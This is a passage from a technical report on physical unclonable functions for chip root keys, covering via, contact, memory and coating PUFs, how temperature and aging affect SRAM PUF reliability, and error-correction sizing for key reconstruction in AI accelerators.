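Vertical plugs called vias connect the layers of metal wiring in a chip, and similar plugs called contacts connect the lowest layer to the transistors. To make either kind of plug, the factory prints a small hole, etches it through the insulator and fills it with metal. If the hole is too small, it may not open all the way, and the plug will fail to make a connection.

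Foundries publish a minimum size at which vias, or connecting holes, form reliably. Kim, Choi and Kim (2014), in *Zero bit error rate id generation circuit using via formation probability*, deliberately drew smaller vias in a 180-nanometer process. At some size below the minimum, about half the vias make a connection, and each via gives one bit depending on whether current can pass. The chip needs neither an extra mask nor a high voltage, and the bits exist as soon as the wafer leaves the factory.

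A metal plug is much less sensitive to temperature and supply voltage than a matched pair of transistors. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *A Physical Unclonable Function With Bit Error Rate < 2.3 × 10⁻⁸*, made a version with undersized contacts at 130 nanometers. They put it through seven reliability tests from JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, and found no errors in 366 chips. They also drew each cell in the format of a standard cell, so design software could scatter the cells among the other logic gates, which makes them harder for an attacker to find.

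Some holes open only partly and leave a connection with an intermediate resistance, which can read either way. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A 325F² Physical Unclonable Function Based on Contact Failure Probability*, calculated which cells to reject during testing. In 100-nanometer chips they had to discard 0.0177 percent, or about one cell in 5,600. None of the remaining 2,367,040 bits, from 1,138 chips, changed in the JEDEC tests. The reported error rate of less than 0.43 per million is one divided by that number of bits, so it reflects how many bits were tested, and the true rate may be lower. The cell's area, 325F², is below the 553F² of the amplifier cell described earlier but nearly three times that of an older planar SRAM cell.

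The foundry must agree to make the undersized holes, and must then make them at the size that keeps the odds even. Before accepting a design, a foundry runs software that compares every shape with the design rules, the minimum sizes and spacings at which it guarantees results. The undersized hole in every PUF cell fails this check, so the designer needs a waiver. At advanced nodes, the foundry also alters the drawn shapes before making the masks, to compensate for optical distortion. It would have to handle the PUF's holes separately, because this correction could otherwise change the holes' intended size.

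Engineers must then find the right contact size by experiment, because the odds of a connection depend on the exposure, the etching and the thickness of the insulator. The foundry keeps adjusting its process so that contacts form more reliably, and an adjustment that helps every other circuit on the wafer could raise the share of connected contacts in the PUF from 50 percent to 60. The bits would then be easier to guess but just as stable, so an error-rate test would not detect the change.

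The Korean company ICTK sells this technology. On its product page, *VIA PUF*, ICTK says the design works from 28 to 5 nanometers and needs no redesign when a customer moves it to another process, but gives no measurements to support this. ICTK's chief technology officer, BongHo Kang, made a narrower claim in an interview with Rambus, a company that sells security designs for chips. He said ICTK had validated the PUF on specific nodes and that customers using those nodes needed no further testing, which implies that other nodes would need it. Kang also said ICTK had made and distributed more than 15 million chips with via PUFs, so the method works in volume production on at least one node.

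The smallest node in the research literature is 28 nanometers. *Contact PUF* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2022) covers it along with 180 and 130 nanometers. In August 2026, ICTK and the security company BTQ finished designing a new security chip with a via PUF. The companies did not name the process in their announcement, Design & Reuse's *BTQ Technologies and ICTK Complete Design of Next-Generation QCIM Security Chip*. ICTK says the technique is available at 5 nanometers, but there is no public data on how evenly the holes form at that node.

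### PUFs in resistive and magnetic memory

Resistive memory, or ReRAM, stores a bit in the resistance of a thin film between two metal wires. Magnetic memory, or MRAM, stores it in the direction a film is magnetized. Both usually sit among the wiring above the transistors. A foundry has to deposit extra layers for them and shape those layers with extra masks.

*A Strong Physically Unclonable Function* (Mahmoodi, Fahimi and colleagues, 2020) describes a ReRAM PUF built to answer challenges instead of producing a single key. It was a 64-by-64 crossbar, a grid with a memory cell wherever a row wire meets a column wire. The half-pitch, half the distance from one wire to the next, was 250 nanometers. The stack in each cell included 30 nanometers of titanium oxide and 1.5 nanometers of aluminum oxide.

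The researchers left the ReRAM cells unprogrammed, which removed the need for programming circuits and kept power consumption low. Unprogrammed cells conduct very little, and their exact resistance varies from cell to cell. The median in this grid was about 22 million ohms.

A 128-bit challenge selects which rows to ground and which two columns to compare. Comparing the currents in the two columns gives one bit, and the circuit combines two such bits into one response bit. Current also leaks through the unselected wires along many side paths, which complicates the relation between challenge and response. A neural network trained on about 500,000 responses predicted new ones no better than chance, whereas a few thousand responses are enough to train a model to predict an arbiter PUF.

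Mahmoodi and colleagues put the number of possible challenges at more than 2^80. Their printed calculation gives about 2^73, but either number is far too large for anyone to record all the responses.

Their error rate of less than 1.4 percent depends on an unusual enrollment, in which the researchers recorded the expected responses at 25, 45 and 65 °C. They then compared each later reading with the set for the nearest temperature. Temperature matters because the currents rise with it at different rates, so the larger of two currents in a cool chip can become the smaller when the chip is hot. The method works only if the verifier knows the chip's temperature, and it still needs a secret table of expected responses, which suits accelerators poorly.

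*Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory to Create a Strong Physically Unclonable Function* (2025) discusses using ReRAM cells that have not yet gone through forming, the first voltage treatment that prepares them to store data. *A Physical Unclonable Function Based on Variations of Write Times in STT-MRAM* (2025) uses the time a magnetic memory cell takes to switch, which manufacturing defects alter. STT-MRAM is the common kind of MRAM, in which a current through the cell flips its magnetization. A survey of memory security, *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025), also cites PUFs in phase-change memory, whose material switches between an ordered and a disordered state.

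An accelerator can use any of these PUFs only if the foundry offers the required memory on the same process as the rest of the chip. Foundries have offered embedded ReRAM and MRAM mainly on older nodes, for microcontrollers and similar products. A designer who already wanted such a memory could get a PUF from it at little extra cost. It would make little sense to add layers across a die of several hundred square millimeters just for a 256-bit secret, since the chip's existing SRAM can supply one.

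### Coatings, enclosures and optical PUFs

A coating PUF covers the chip with a protective layer full of randomly placed particles. Sensors in the top layer of wiring measure the coating's capacitance, the amount of charge it holds at a given voltage, which depends on the particles near each sensor. Drilling or etching through the coating to reach the circuits disturbs the particles, which changes the readings and destroys the key.

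An enclosure PUF applies the same idea to a whole circuit board. The board sits inside a cover or wrapped foil that contains a dense mesh of fine electrodes, and a circuit inside measures the capacitance between many pairs of electrodes. Small differences in spacing and thickness give each enclosure its own capacitance pattern. At enrollment, the system derives a root key from that pattern, then uses the key to encrypt whatever it has to protect.

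At each power-up, the circuit measures the mesh again and tries to reconstruct the key. If someone has cut the cover open, some electrodes have broken or moved and their capacitances no longer match, so the reconstruction fails and the protected data stays encrypted. A conventional tamper-detecting enclosure stores its key and must erase it at the moment of intrusion, so it needs a battery to power the monitoring even when the system is off. An enclosure PUF needs similar monitoring only while the system is running, because the key is then in working memory.

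Error correction weakens this kind of protection. It has to correct for the changes that temperature and humidity cause, but each additional error it can correct also lets an attacker drill a little more without losing the key. An SRAM PUF does not face this conflict, because nobody expects it to react to tampering.

Optical PUFs, which derive from Pappu's epoxy plates, need a light source, a scattering material and a detector. They work well as tags that an inspector examines with a separate reader. A chip that reads its own optical PUF would need all three parts in its package.

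Accelerators are awkward to coat or enclose. The die usually faces downward, with thousands of solder connections over the wiring where a coating would go, and its back presses against a cooler that removes roughly a kilowatt of heat. An enclosure could go around the board or the server, but it would need openings for coolant, power and network cables. Its key would also identify the enclosure rather than the chip, and would change if the owner moved the accelerator to another enclosure. A verifier interested in particular chips would therefore still want a secret inside each die.

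### Why compatibility with CMOS is not enough

An ordinary CMOS process, the standard technology for logic chips, can make both SRAM PUFs and oxide-breakdown PUFs, so CMOS compatibility does not distinguish them. Synopsys' *Scalability, Security and Reliability with One-Time Programmable Non-Volatile Memory* argues that antifuses require no changes from the foundry, because programming breaks the thin oxide that the process already provides.

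An SRAM PUF is much quicker to move to a new node than an oxide-breakdown PUF. The logic around an SRAM PUF is soft IP, so a designer can move it immediately. An oxide-breakdown PUF isn't available on the new node until its vendor has redesigned the high-voltage circuits, made test chips and completed the reliability tests. It needs no extra masks, but that is of little help if the vendor has no macro for the node.

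Moving an SRAM PUF to the new node brings a different uncertainty. In Chuang's example, the spread of threshold differences between transistors falls from 20 to 10 millivolts as a process matures. If the noise stays the same, about twice as many cells are too close to balance to be reliable. The buyer has to measure the worst-case error rate before choosing an error-correcting code, and a later change to the manufacturing recipe could make that code inadequate. Chuang is arguing for a competing product, but the point agrees with the bias patterns that Masoumian and colleagues found in real memories. An SRAM PUF leaves more of the measuring to the buyer, but it is available earlier than an oxide-breakdown PUF, which requires more work from its vendor before release.

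The wait may matter little to an accelerator designer. Large chips need one-time programmable memory anyway, to store settings and to record which faulty memory rows to replace with spares. If the designer already plans to license antifuse memory for those purposes, the die will have the high-voltage circuits with or without a PUF, and eMemory sells the memory and the PUF in a single macro.

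## How temperature, supply voltage and aging change the response

An SRAM cell's start-up value can depend on a difference of a few hundredths of a volt between two transistors. That difference changes within seconds as the chip heats up and slowly over years of use, and electrical noise adds random variation at every power-up. An accelerator must recover the same root key throughout its life, so its designer needs to know how many bits will be wrong in the worst case, which might be a hot restart after several years of use.

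*Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (Wang, Selimis and colleagues, 2020) puts the limit of error correction at about 25 percent wrong bits, but correction requires a lot of overhead well before that point.

### Hotter or colder than at enrollment

A change in temperature shifts the threshold voltages of a cell's transistors by slightly different amounts, so a nearly balanced cell can begin to lean toward the other value. Heat also increases thermal noise, the random motion of electrons, which makes nearly balanced cells less predictable.

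Both effects appear in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*. The researchers tested two closely related 90-nanometer microcontrollers from STMicroelectronics, with 14 boards of each model. They built a reference response for each board from 50 readings at 25 °C, then took 50 new readings at each of three temperatures. The average error rates were:

| Model | 10 °C | 25 °C | 50 °C |
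|---|---|---|---|
| F401RE | 5.29% | 3.87% | 5.35% |
| F446RE | 6.79% | 4.24% | 7.72% |

Errors rose on both sides of 25 °C. Repeated readings at a single temperature varied least at 10 °C and most at 50 °C. A cold chip's response is therefore steady but somewhat different from the enrolled one, while a hot chip's response is both shifted and noisier. These data suggest that the temperature itself also matters, although the researchers write that only the difference from the enrollment temperature does. Enrolling a chip at 50 °C would remove the shift but not the extra noise.

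A correction method that tolerated 5 wrong bits in 128 recovered the reference for both models at 25 °C but failed at 10 and 50 °C, where error rates were a few percentage points higher. At 50 °C the F446RE had 44 percent more errors than the other model, and the researchers could not explain why. Results from one memory may therefore not apply to another, even in the same product family.

Researchers from Delft University of Technology and Intrinsic ID tested newer memories in *Reliability analysis of FinFET based SRAM PUFs*. They used one product at each of three nodes, with an enrollment reading at 25 °C:

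| Chip | Node | Readings per temperature | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson TX2 | 16 nm | 10 | 14% |
| NXP i.MX 8M Mini | 14 nm | 10 | 10% |
| Xilinx Versal | 7 nm | 100 | 11% |

The paper elsewhere gives a maximum of 13 percent for all the measurements, so the 16-nanometer figure is uncertain by about a percentage point. The researchers did not cool the 7-nanometer chip below freezing, to avoid damaging it. Its transistors were probably hotter than the surrounding air, but the researchers had no reading of the chip's internal temperature, so the difference is unknown.

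They call the effect of temperature "marginal" because heat increases both the mismatch between transistors, which makes cells more strongly skewed, and the noise, and the two roughly cancel. That description is fair if the question is whether error correction can handle the errors, but it is less helpful to an engineer choosing a code. In a later experiment on the same NXP model, described below, the error rate started at 4 to 6 percent at 25 °C, so a maximum of 10 percent suggests that temperature can roughly double it.

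Even so, the FinFET results are much better than some older ones. The Delft researchers compare them with a maximum error rate of about 28 percent for flat 40-nanometer transistors, which would exceed the 25 percent limit. They take that figure from *Intelligent Voltage Ramp-Up Time Adaptation for Temperature Noise Reduction* (Cortez, Hamdioui and colleagues, 2015).

At least two of the three FinFET chips use low-power processes, whereas an accelerator is more likely to use high-performance transistors. In the Delft paper's simulations, high-performance cells had an error rate of 1 to 3 percent, compared with 6 to 12 percent for low-power cells. High-performance transistors have lower thresholds, so the same manufacturing variation skews their cells more strongly. But the researchers reused the noise settings from the low-power simulations and did not test a high-performance memory. The prediction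 is encouraging, but measurements on an accelerator's own SRAM would have to confirm it.

### When heat changes the bias

The stripes in the 7-nanometer Xilinx and 14-nanometer NXP memories, where groups of columns tend alternately toward 1 and 0, also depend on temperature. Masoumian and colleagues attribute this to the uneven power wiring that they think causes the stripes. A warmer cell draws more current as it powers up, so an inverter supplied through a wire with more resistance falls further behind the cell's other inverter. Heat also raises the resistance of the copper wire by about 0.4 percent per degree, which adds to the lag.

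In the 7-nanometer memory, the bias was still growing at 45 °C, the highest temperature measured. In the 14-nanometer memory, measured from −20 to 75 °C, the bias leveled off above about 15 °C. Other designs showed no such pattern, so the problem seems to come from how a particular memory distributes power, not from FinFETs in general.

A bias that changes with temperature causes errors and makes bits easier to guess. If the share of ones in a stripe rises from 52 percent at enrollment to 57 percent in a later reading, at least 5 percent of its cells must have changed value.

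The effect on secrecy depends on the temperature at enrollment, because the root key comes from the enrolled response. Enrolling a chip hot gives a more biased, and therefore more predictable, response than enrolling it cool, but a chip enrolled cool will show more errors when it later starts up hot. For a memory with these stripes, enrolling cool is safer, because the extra errors can be measured and corrected, while making up for lost unpredictability requires starting from a longer response.

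Masoumian and colleagues suggest redrawing the cell so that both inverters connect to the same supply line. That would remove the cause, but designers would have to give up the foundry's standard memory, and being able to use that memory is much of the reason for choosing an SRAM PUF. Slowing the power-up is easier.

### Supply voltage and power-up speed

A final supply voltage slightly above or below normal has little effect on the reading, because a cell takes its value while the supply is still rising, soon after its pull-up transistors begin to conduct. The Delft study of the three FinFET chips left voltage out of its simulations because earlier work had found only a small effect.

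Synopsys has tested a wider range than these studies. Bijnens and van der Leest list temperatures from −55 to 150 °C, supply voltages 20 percent above and below normal, and humidity up to 80 percent. They report an average error rate below about 15 percent across all these conditions, but do not give the number of chips or separate the results by process. Individual chips can also have error rates well above the average. The published maximums of 10 to 14 percent cover fewer conditions, but they are more useful for choosing an error-correcting code.

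The speed at which the supply voltage rises has more effect on the reading. During a fast rise, large currents flow while the cell settles, so differences in the wiring have more influence than during a slow rise, when the transistors' threshold voltages matter more. In the 2023 simulations of 14-nanometer cells, a rise time of 50 microseconds brought the share of ones back to about half and removed the stripes. In the 2025 simulations, rise time affected the error rate far less than three simulated years of aging did.

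The best rise time may also depend on temperature. Cortez and colleagues proposed adjusting it to the chip's temperature to reduce noise. An accelerator company designs its own power switches, so it could test the Delft researchers' simulation results on real FinFET chips. The factory tester and the finished server should also raise the supply voltage at the same speed, or some cells may start differently in the server than they did at enrollment.

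### How stored data ages a cell

Bias temperature instability (BTI) is a slow rise in a transistor's threshold voltage, the gate voltage it needs to conduct, while the transistor is kept switched on. ("Bias" here means the applied gate voltage, not a response's tendency toward 0 or 1.) The rise occurs because charge collects in defects in and around the gate insulator. Higher temperature and higher supply voltage both speed it up.

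The value stored in an SRAM cell determines which of its transistors age. A cell may power up as 1, with its left output high, because its left pull-up transistor has the lower threshold voltage.

1. While the cell holds the 1, the left pull-up and the right pull-down stay on. The other two transistors in the inverters are off.
2. BTI raises the thresholds of the two transistors that are on. These are the same two that produced the 1.
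3. At the next power-up, the left pull-up has less of a lead. If it has lost its lead entirely, the cell may start as 0.

In the simulated 65-nanometer cell, the start-up value was predictable if the combined mismatch M was more than 0.05 volts from zero. Bhargava and Mai put the permanent part of the threshold shift at about 0.01 to 0.04 volts after years of stress. Suppose M starts at 0.06 volts and the cell's stronger pull-up transistor shifts by 0.03 volts. Under the formula for the simulated cell, M falls by 0.765 × 0.03, or about 0.023 volts, to 0.037 volts, and the start-up value is no longer certain. Aging in the pull-down transistor reduces M a little further.

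An SRAM PUF ages badly if it stays powered on with its start-up values in place. This weakens every cell, even if no one writes harmful data to it.

Part of the shift fades once the voltage is removed. Santana-Andreo, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability improvement of SRAM PUFs*, tracked this recovery in each cell of an 832-cell, 65-nanometer test chip. They stored each cell's usual start-up value, then raised the supply from its normal 1.2 volts to 2.5 volts for 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). Afterward, they left the cells unpowered between measurements.

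| Time of measurement | Average error rate | Cells with any errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before stress | 0.78% | 44 |
| Right after stress | 7.93% | 132 |
| 1.5 days later | 5.50% | 95 |
| 5 days later | 5.29% | 98 |
| 14 days later | 5.33% | 95 |

Most of the recovery came in the first day and a half, and about two-thirds of the added errors remained after two weeks. Some cells had reversed, from always starting as 1 to always starting as 0. A majority vote over repeated readings can remove errors caused by noise, but it cannot correct a reversed cell, which starts with the same wrong value every time.

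The researchers also saw effects that BTI alone did not explain. While a cell holds a value, two of its inverters' transistors are off with the full supply voltage across them, which can age them through non-conductive hot-carrier injection. In tests on separate transistors, this mechanism strengthened the pull-ups that were off by about as much as BTI weakened those that were on, and its effect faded more slowly. Both changes push the cell toward the start-up value opposite to the one it held. The test used more than twice the normal voltage, which may exaggerate the effect, and Santana-Andreo and colleagues stress that the balance between the mechanisms differs in newer processes. For example, BTI in pull-down transistors was negligible in their tests but can be as strong as in pull-ups where the gates use newer materials.

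The researchers measured skew by lowering the supply voltage until a cell lost its stored value. The 223 most strongly skewed cells made no errors at any point in the experiment.

### Storing the inverse

If holding a 1 weakens a cell's tendency to start as 1, holding a 0 should strengthen that tendency, because it ages the transistors that would have produced a 0. Maes and van der Leest tested this in an accelerated aging experiment on 65-nanometer memory, described in *Countering the effects of silicon aging on SRAM PUFs* (2014). Many of the data patterns they tried did less harm than leaving the start-up values in place, and some made the PUF more reliable over time. Engineers call these anti-aging patterns.

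The method needs no new circuit. After reading the start-up values, the chip writes back their inverse. It is better to invert the corrected response than the latest reading, because a few cells will have started with the wrong value, and storing the inverse of that value would make those cells more likely to start wrong again.

Clearing the memory to all zeros, a common precaution, doesn't have the same effect. A stored 0 pushes every cell toward starting as 1, so cells that normally start as 1 become steadier, those that normally start as 0 become less steady, and the response becomes biased toward 1.

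The inverse pattern is also a security risk, because anyone who can read it can flip the bits and obtain the response. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* recommends overwriting the response after use, both to hide it and to slow aging, but an exact inverse only slows aging. Software must not be able to read the block while it holds the inverse.

A factory could strengthen the cells before shipping by storing the inverse of their response in them while the chip is hot. According to Bhargava and Mai, this takes more than 20 hours and ages the whole chip. Santana-Andreo and colleagues warn that some cells may drift back after such treatment.

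### Eighteen weeks at 75 °C

The most direct evidence on aging in FinFETs is a 2025 experiment by Masoumian and colleagues, from Delft and Synopsys. They tested two memories on each of two boards with NXP's 14-nanometer i.MX 8M Mini, the general on-chip RAM and a memory tied closely to a processor core. They took reference readings at 25 °C, then kept the memories at 75 °C for a total of 18 weeks while the cells held their data, returning to 25 °C for each set of readings. They read every cell ten times at each stage.

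In all four memories, the error rate rose in cells that held their start-up values and fell in cells that held the inverse. In the first case, it began at 4 to 6 percent, depending on the memory, rose by roughly 6 percentage points and stayed below 13 percent. In the second, it fell by about 3 points. The researchers plotted the number of strongly skewed cells for only one memory, where it fell in the first case and rose in the second.

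The experiment used only two boards, so it provides little evidence of how much aging varies from chip to chip. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size, because the direction agrees with the mechanism and with the earlier 65-nanometer results.

To convert hot weeks into ordinary ones, the researchers used an acceleration factor:

AF = (V_stress / V_nominal)^(α/n) × exp[(E/k) × (1/T_stress − 1/T_nominal) × 1/n]

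V is the supply voltage and T is the temperature in kelvins. The exponent α is 3.5 and determines how steeply the threshold shift grows with voltage. The time exponent n is 0.25, so the shift grows with the fourth root of time. The activation energy E is −0.02 electronvolts and determines the effect of temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin.

Dividing by n converts a larger shift into a longer time. If hot transistors shift 12 percent more than cool ones in the same period, the cool ones need 1.12⁴, or about 1.6, times as long to shift by the same amount.

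The supply voltage was normal in this experiment, so the first factor is 1. For the second, 75 °C is 348 kelvins and 25 °C is 298:

- E/k = −0.02 / (8.62 × 10⁻⁵) = −232
- 1/348 − 1/298 = −0.000482
- AF = exp(−232 × −0.000482 × 4) = exp(0.447) = 1.56

Eighteen weeks at 75 °C therefore correspond to about 28 weeks at 25 °C, or a little over half a year. The result is sensitive to the activation energy. Doubling it to −0.04 electronvolts would give a factor of 2.4, so the same 18 weeks would correspond to about ten months.

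Supply voltage has a much steeper effect on aging. Its exponent is 3.5/0.25, or 14, so a supply 5 percent above normal doubles the speed of aging, and one 10 percent above normal nearly quadruples it. By the same formula, the 10,000 seconds at 2.5 volts in the 65-nanometer experiment equal about nine years at 1.2 volts. That estimate is rough because it extrapolates by a factor of nearly 30,000 in time and leaves out the second aging mechanism.

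For an AI accelerator, it matters more that the acceleration factor depends on the temperature chosen as normal. If a chip normally runs at 75 °C, testing it at 75 °C does not speed up its aging, so the 18 weeks of testing represent only 18 weeks of its life.

### Does the error rate keep climbing?

Masoumian and colleagues calculate that the error rate rises by 1 to 1.2 percentage points per month of equivalent use. They extrapolate this linearly to an increase of at least 36 points over three years. Added to the starting error rate, that would put about 40 percent of the bits in error. At 50 percent, a reading would have no relation to the enrolled response. An SRAM PUF without anti-aging would pass the 25 percent limit after about a year and a half.

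In the paper's model, the threshold shift grows with the fourth root of time, so the straight line does not fit it. Three years is six times as long as six months, and the fourth root of 6 is about 1.57, so a rise of 6 points at six months becomes about 9 points at three years.

| Equivalent time at 25 °C | Rise, straight line | Rise, fourth root of time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 points | 6 points |
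| 1 year | 12 points | 7 points |
| 3 years | 36 points | 9 points |
| 10 years | 120 points | 13 points |

The last row shows that the straight line must fail at some point, since an error rate can't exceed 100 percent.

The fourth-root figures are based on the assumption that added errors are proportional to the threshold shift. This is reasonable while the shift is small, because cells close to balance have mismatches spread fairly evenly around zero, and doubling the shift moves about twice as many of them past the balance point. The assumption becomes less accurate as the shift approaches the typical mismatch between transistors.

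The researchers simulated 400 cells at 75 °C for 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, and found that about 17.5 percent of the cells would need correction, or 4.5 percent with the inverse stored. The simulated period is 9.2 times as long as the 18-week test at the same temperature. If errors grow with the fourth root of time, the measured rise of 6 points would be multiplied by 1.74 to about 10, for a total error rate of 14 to 16 percent. This is close to the simulated 17.5 percent and far from the 40 percent that the straight line predicts.

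Intrinsic ID (2023) gives a lifetime of more than 25 years in a fact sheet for its PUF software. Under the fourth-root rule, a chip like these would reach an error rate of roughly 20 to 25 percent after 25 years at 25 °C without anti-aging. That is at the edge of what error correction can handle, and a hot or cold reading would add more errors. The claim is more plausible with anti-aging, which the company's products include. Bijnens and van der Leest say the technique lets Synopsys guarantee reliability for life, but they base this on accelerated tests whose results they do not give.

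### Two years at room temperature

To avoid the problem of acceleration, Wang and colleagues at Intrinsic ID ran 16 Arduino Leonardo boards at room temperature and normal voltage from February 2017 to February 2019. These boards are small hobbyist computers with 2.5 kilobytes of SRAM. Every 5.4 seconds, the equipment switched each board on for 3.8 seconds, read its start-up values and switched it off for 1.6 seconds, for a total of about 11 million power-ups per board.

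The average error rate rose from 2.49 to 2.97 percent, and the worst board's rose from 2.72 to 3.25 percent. Errors grew faster in the early months than after the first year, which is consistent with the fourth-root rule. The share of ones barely changed, so aging did not make the responses noticeably easier to guess.

The researchers express the rise as 0.74 percent a month, which is relative growth and amounts to only 0.02 percentage points a month. Masoumian and colleagues compare this figure with their own 1 to 1.2 percent a month at 14 nanometers and conclude that older technology ages more slowly. Their figure is in percentage points, however, so the monthly rise at 14 nanometers was at least 50 times as large, not about one and a half times.

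Some of that gap comes from averaging over different periods, because aging slows down over time. If the Arduino boards followed the fourth-root rule, about 0.34 points of their rise came in the first six months, compared with roughly 6 points for the NXP chips, which is still an almost twentyfold difference.

The manufacturing process may account for part of the difference. Masoumian and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which aging affected a 16-nanometer FinFET memory more than a planar 28-nanometer one. But the Arduino boards were also off 30 percent of the time, when the recoverable part of the shift could fade.

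Wang and colleagues describe another way that frequent restarts helped. When a cell has aged to the point of balance, it sometimes starts with the opposite value. While it holds that value, the other pair of transistors ages, which pushes the cell back toward its original value. On a board that restarts every few seconds, this correction happens constantly. A cell that holds one value for months can instead age past the balance point and consistently start with the opposite value.

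Wang and colleagues conclude that accelerated tests exaggerate aging, based on a comparison with an accelerated test of 65-nanometer chips in which errors rose from 5.3 to 7.2 percent over the equivalent of two years. But the comparison involves different chips, and the constant power cycling makes it hard to apply to a machine that stays on.

### Aging inside an accelerator

AI accelerators run hot for long periods and seldom restart. Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, point out that training a large model can take hundreds of GPU-years and that one failed processor can force the whole job to start again. Operators therefore have good reason to keep the machines running. The paper also notes that aging gets worse at smaller nodes and at higher temperatures and voltages, all of which apply to these chips. A PUF's memory shares the die with the arithmetic units,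 so it gets hot even when idle.

The longest high-temperature test described here ran for 18 weeks on 14-nanometer chips at normal voltage, but an accelerator may be built on a newer node and run for five years. The foundry's usual lifetime tests do not supply the missing data, because a memory can still store data correctly after many of its cells have changed their start-up values.

The experiments also did not cover infrequent power cycling well. The Arduino boards restarted every few seconds. The NXP boards came closer to an accelerator's routine, but the longest gap between readings was five weeks, while an accelerator might run for several months without restarting.

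After a long run, the time a chip spends powered off before the next reading also matters more. In the 65-nanometer experiment, the error rate was 7.93 percent right after the stress and 5.50 percent after a day and a half without power. A server that restarts after a brief interruption has to read its PUF before the recoverable shift has faded. If the chip fails to reconstruct its root key, the next attempt might succeed after a day or two without power.

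An ordinary reset may not produce a new PUF reading. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* notes that a microcontroller's system reset generally leaves the SRAM powered. A brief dip in the supply can also trigger a reset without clearing the cells. The chip would then read old data instead of start-up values and fail to recover its key. An accelerator's reset sequence would have to cut power to the PUF's memory.

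After a long shutdown, the chip reads its PUF before heavy work has warmed it up, so its working temperature matters mainly through its effect on aging. After a crash, the silicon may still be hot. The researchers read their aged 14-nanometer chips only at 25 °C, so they did not measure the combined effect of age and heat. If the effects simply add, a 13 percent error rate after aging would rise by 5 points with temperature, to about 18 percent. That is within the 25 percent limit, but well above either published maximum for the NXP chip.

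A separate power switch for the PUF's memory, like the one in Microchip's processor, would avoid most of this aging, because BTI needs voltage and cells that are off hardly age. If the chip powered the block for one second at each of 100 restarts over its life, the total of 100 seconds of stress at 75 °C would add about 0.3 points to the error rate by the fourth-root rule, compared with the 6 points added in 18 weeks. The chip would have to hold the root key somewhere else while it runs.

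If the memory has to stay on, it can store the inverse of the response, a method that has worked on two 14-nanometer boards. The advantage of switching the memory off is that no copy of the response, inverted or not, remains in the block. The FinFET experiments did not keep a block off between readings, so the estimate of 0.3 points still needs to be tested on a hot chip whose PUF memory has its own power switch.

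## Turning noisy bits into a reliable key

The designer of an SRAM PUF must choose an error-correcting code before the chip is made. The choice depends on the highest error rate the chip will ever have and on how hard its response is to guess. A fresh FinFET memory typically has an error rate of about 5 percent near its enrollment temperature, and 15 percent is a plausible worst case after aging or at extreme temperatures. These two rates lead to quite different designs.

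### The code-offset method at full size

A fuzzy extractor is a procedure that turns a noisy, imperfectly random reading into a stable key. It corrects the errors, then condenses the corrected bits into the key, usually with a hash function. The eight-bit example at the start of this report used the code-offset method to correct errors. Bösch, Guajardo and colleagues describe the same method for real responses in *Efficient Helper Data Key Extractor on FPGAs*. Let x be the enrolled response, w a random codeword (one of the code's agreed patterns) and e the errors in a later reading. The operation ⊕, or XOR, compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

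- Enrollment: publish p = x ⊕ w, and compute the root key as hash(x).
- Reconstruction: read x ⊕ e and compute (x ⊕ e) ⊕ p = w ⊕ e.
- Decode w ⊕ e to get w, compute x = p ⊕ w, and hash x again.

The response cancels out in the second step, leaving the codeword with exactly the errors of the new reading.

Designers can choose a universal hash function, which provably makes the key nearly uniform. *Efficient Fuzzy Extraction of PUF-Induced Secrets* (Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, 2016) reports that this proof entails a substantial loss of min-entropy. In practice, most key generators avoid the loss by using an ordinary cryptographic hash and assuming that it behaves like an ideal random function.

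A common choice of code combines two simple ones. The [24,12,8] Golay code turns 12 bits into 24, and any two of its codewords differ in at least 8 positions, so it can correct any 3 errors. That is far too few for a bad memory. Bösch and colleagues calculate that at 15 percent errors a 23-bit version of the code fails in 46 percent of blocks. Repetition reduces the error rate to a level the Golay code can handle. With five cells per bit, a block works as follows:

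1. At enrollment, the chip draws 12 random bits, encodes them as 24 and writes each of those five times, which gives 120 bits.
2. It XORs them with the start-up values of 120 cells. The result is 120 bits of helper data.
3. Later, it XORs a fresh reading with the helper data and takes a majority vote in each group of five. This gives 24 bits, nearly all of them correct.
4. The Golay decoder corrects up to three that are still wrong.
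5. The chip encodes the corrected bits again and XORs them with the helper data, which recovers the enrolled values of the 120 cells.

Each block carries 12 secret bits, so a 256-bit key needs 22 blocks (264 bits). The chip then hashes all the recovered cells into the root key.

### How many cells the key needs

A usual target is at most one failure per million key reconstructions. Bösch and colleagues justify it by comparison with ordinary hardware failures. At five failures per billion hours of operation, a low rate for the chips they considered, a device has a 0.066 percent chance of failing within 15 years. The target is less conservative than it looks, because it applies to a single reconstruction while the hardware figure covers a device's whole lifetime. If 100,000 accelerators each restarted 100 times, a rate of exactly one in a million would produce about ten failures. Most of those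 chips would probably recover the key on a second try, because noise differs from one reading to the next.

To check a design against the target, assume that every bit has the same error rate and that errors are independent. With five cells per bit and 5 percent errors, a majority vote is wrong when three or more of the five cells are wrong:

q = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116

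A Golay block fails when four or more of its 24 votes are wrong. Exactly four is by far the likeliest case:

10,626 × q⁴ × (1 − q)²⁰ ≈ 1.87 × 10⁻⁸

Here 10,626 is the number of ways to choose 4 positions from 24. Adding the cases with five or more wrong votes brings the total to 1.88 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying by 22 blocks gives a failure probability of about 0.41 in a million for the whole key. The same steps at 15 percent lead to 13 cells per bit:

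| | 5% errors, 5 cells per bit | 15% errors, 13 cells per bit |
|---|---|---|
| A vote is wrong | 0.00116 | 0.00127 |
| A Golay block fails | 1.88 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.69 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The key fails | 0.41 in a million | 0.59 in a million |
| The key fails with two fewer cells per bit | 575 in a million | 11 in a million |
| Cells for 22 blocks | 2,640 | 6,864 |

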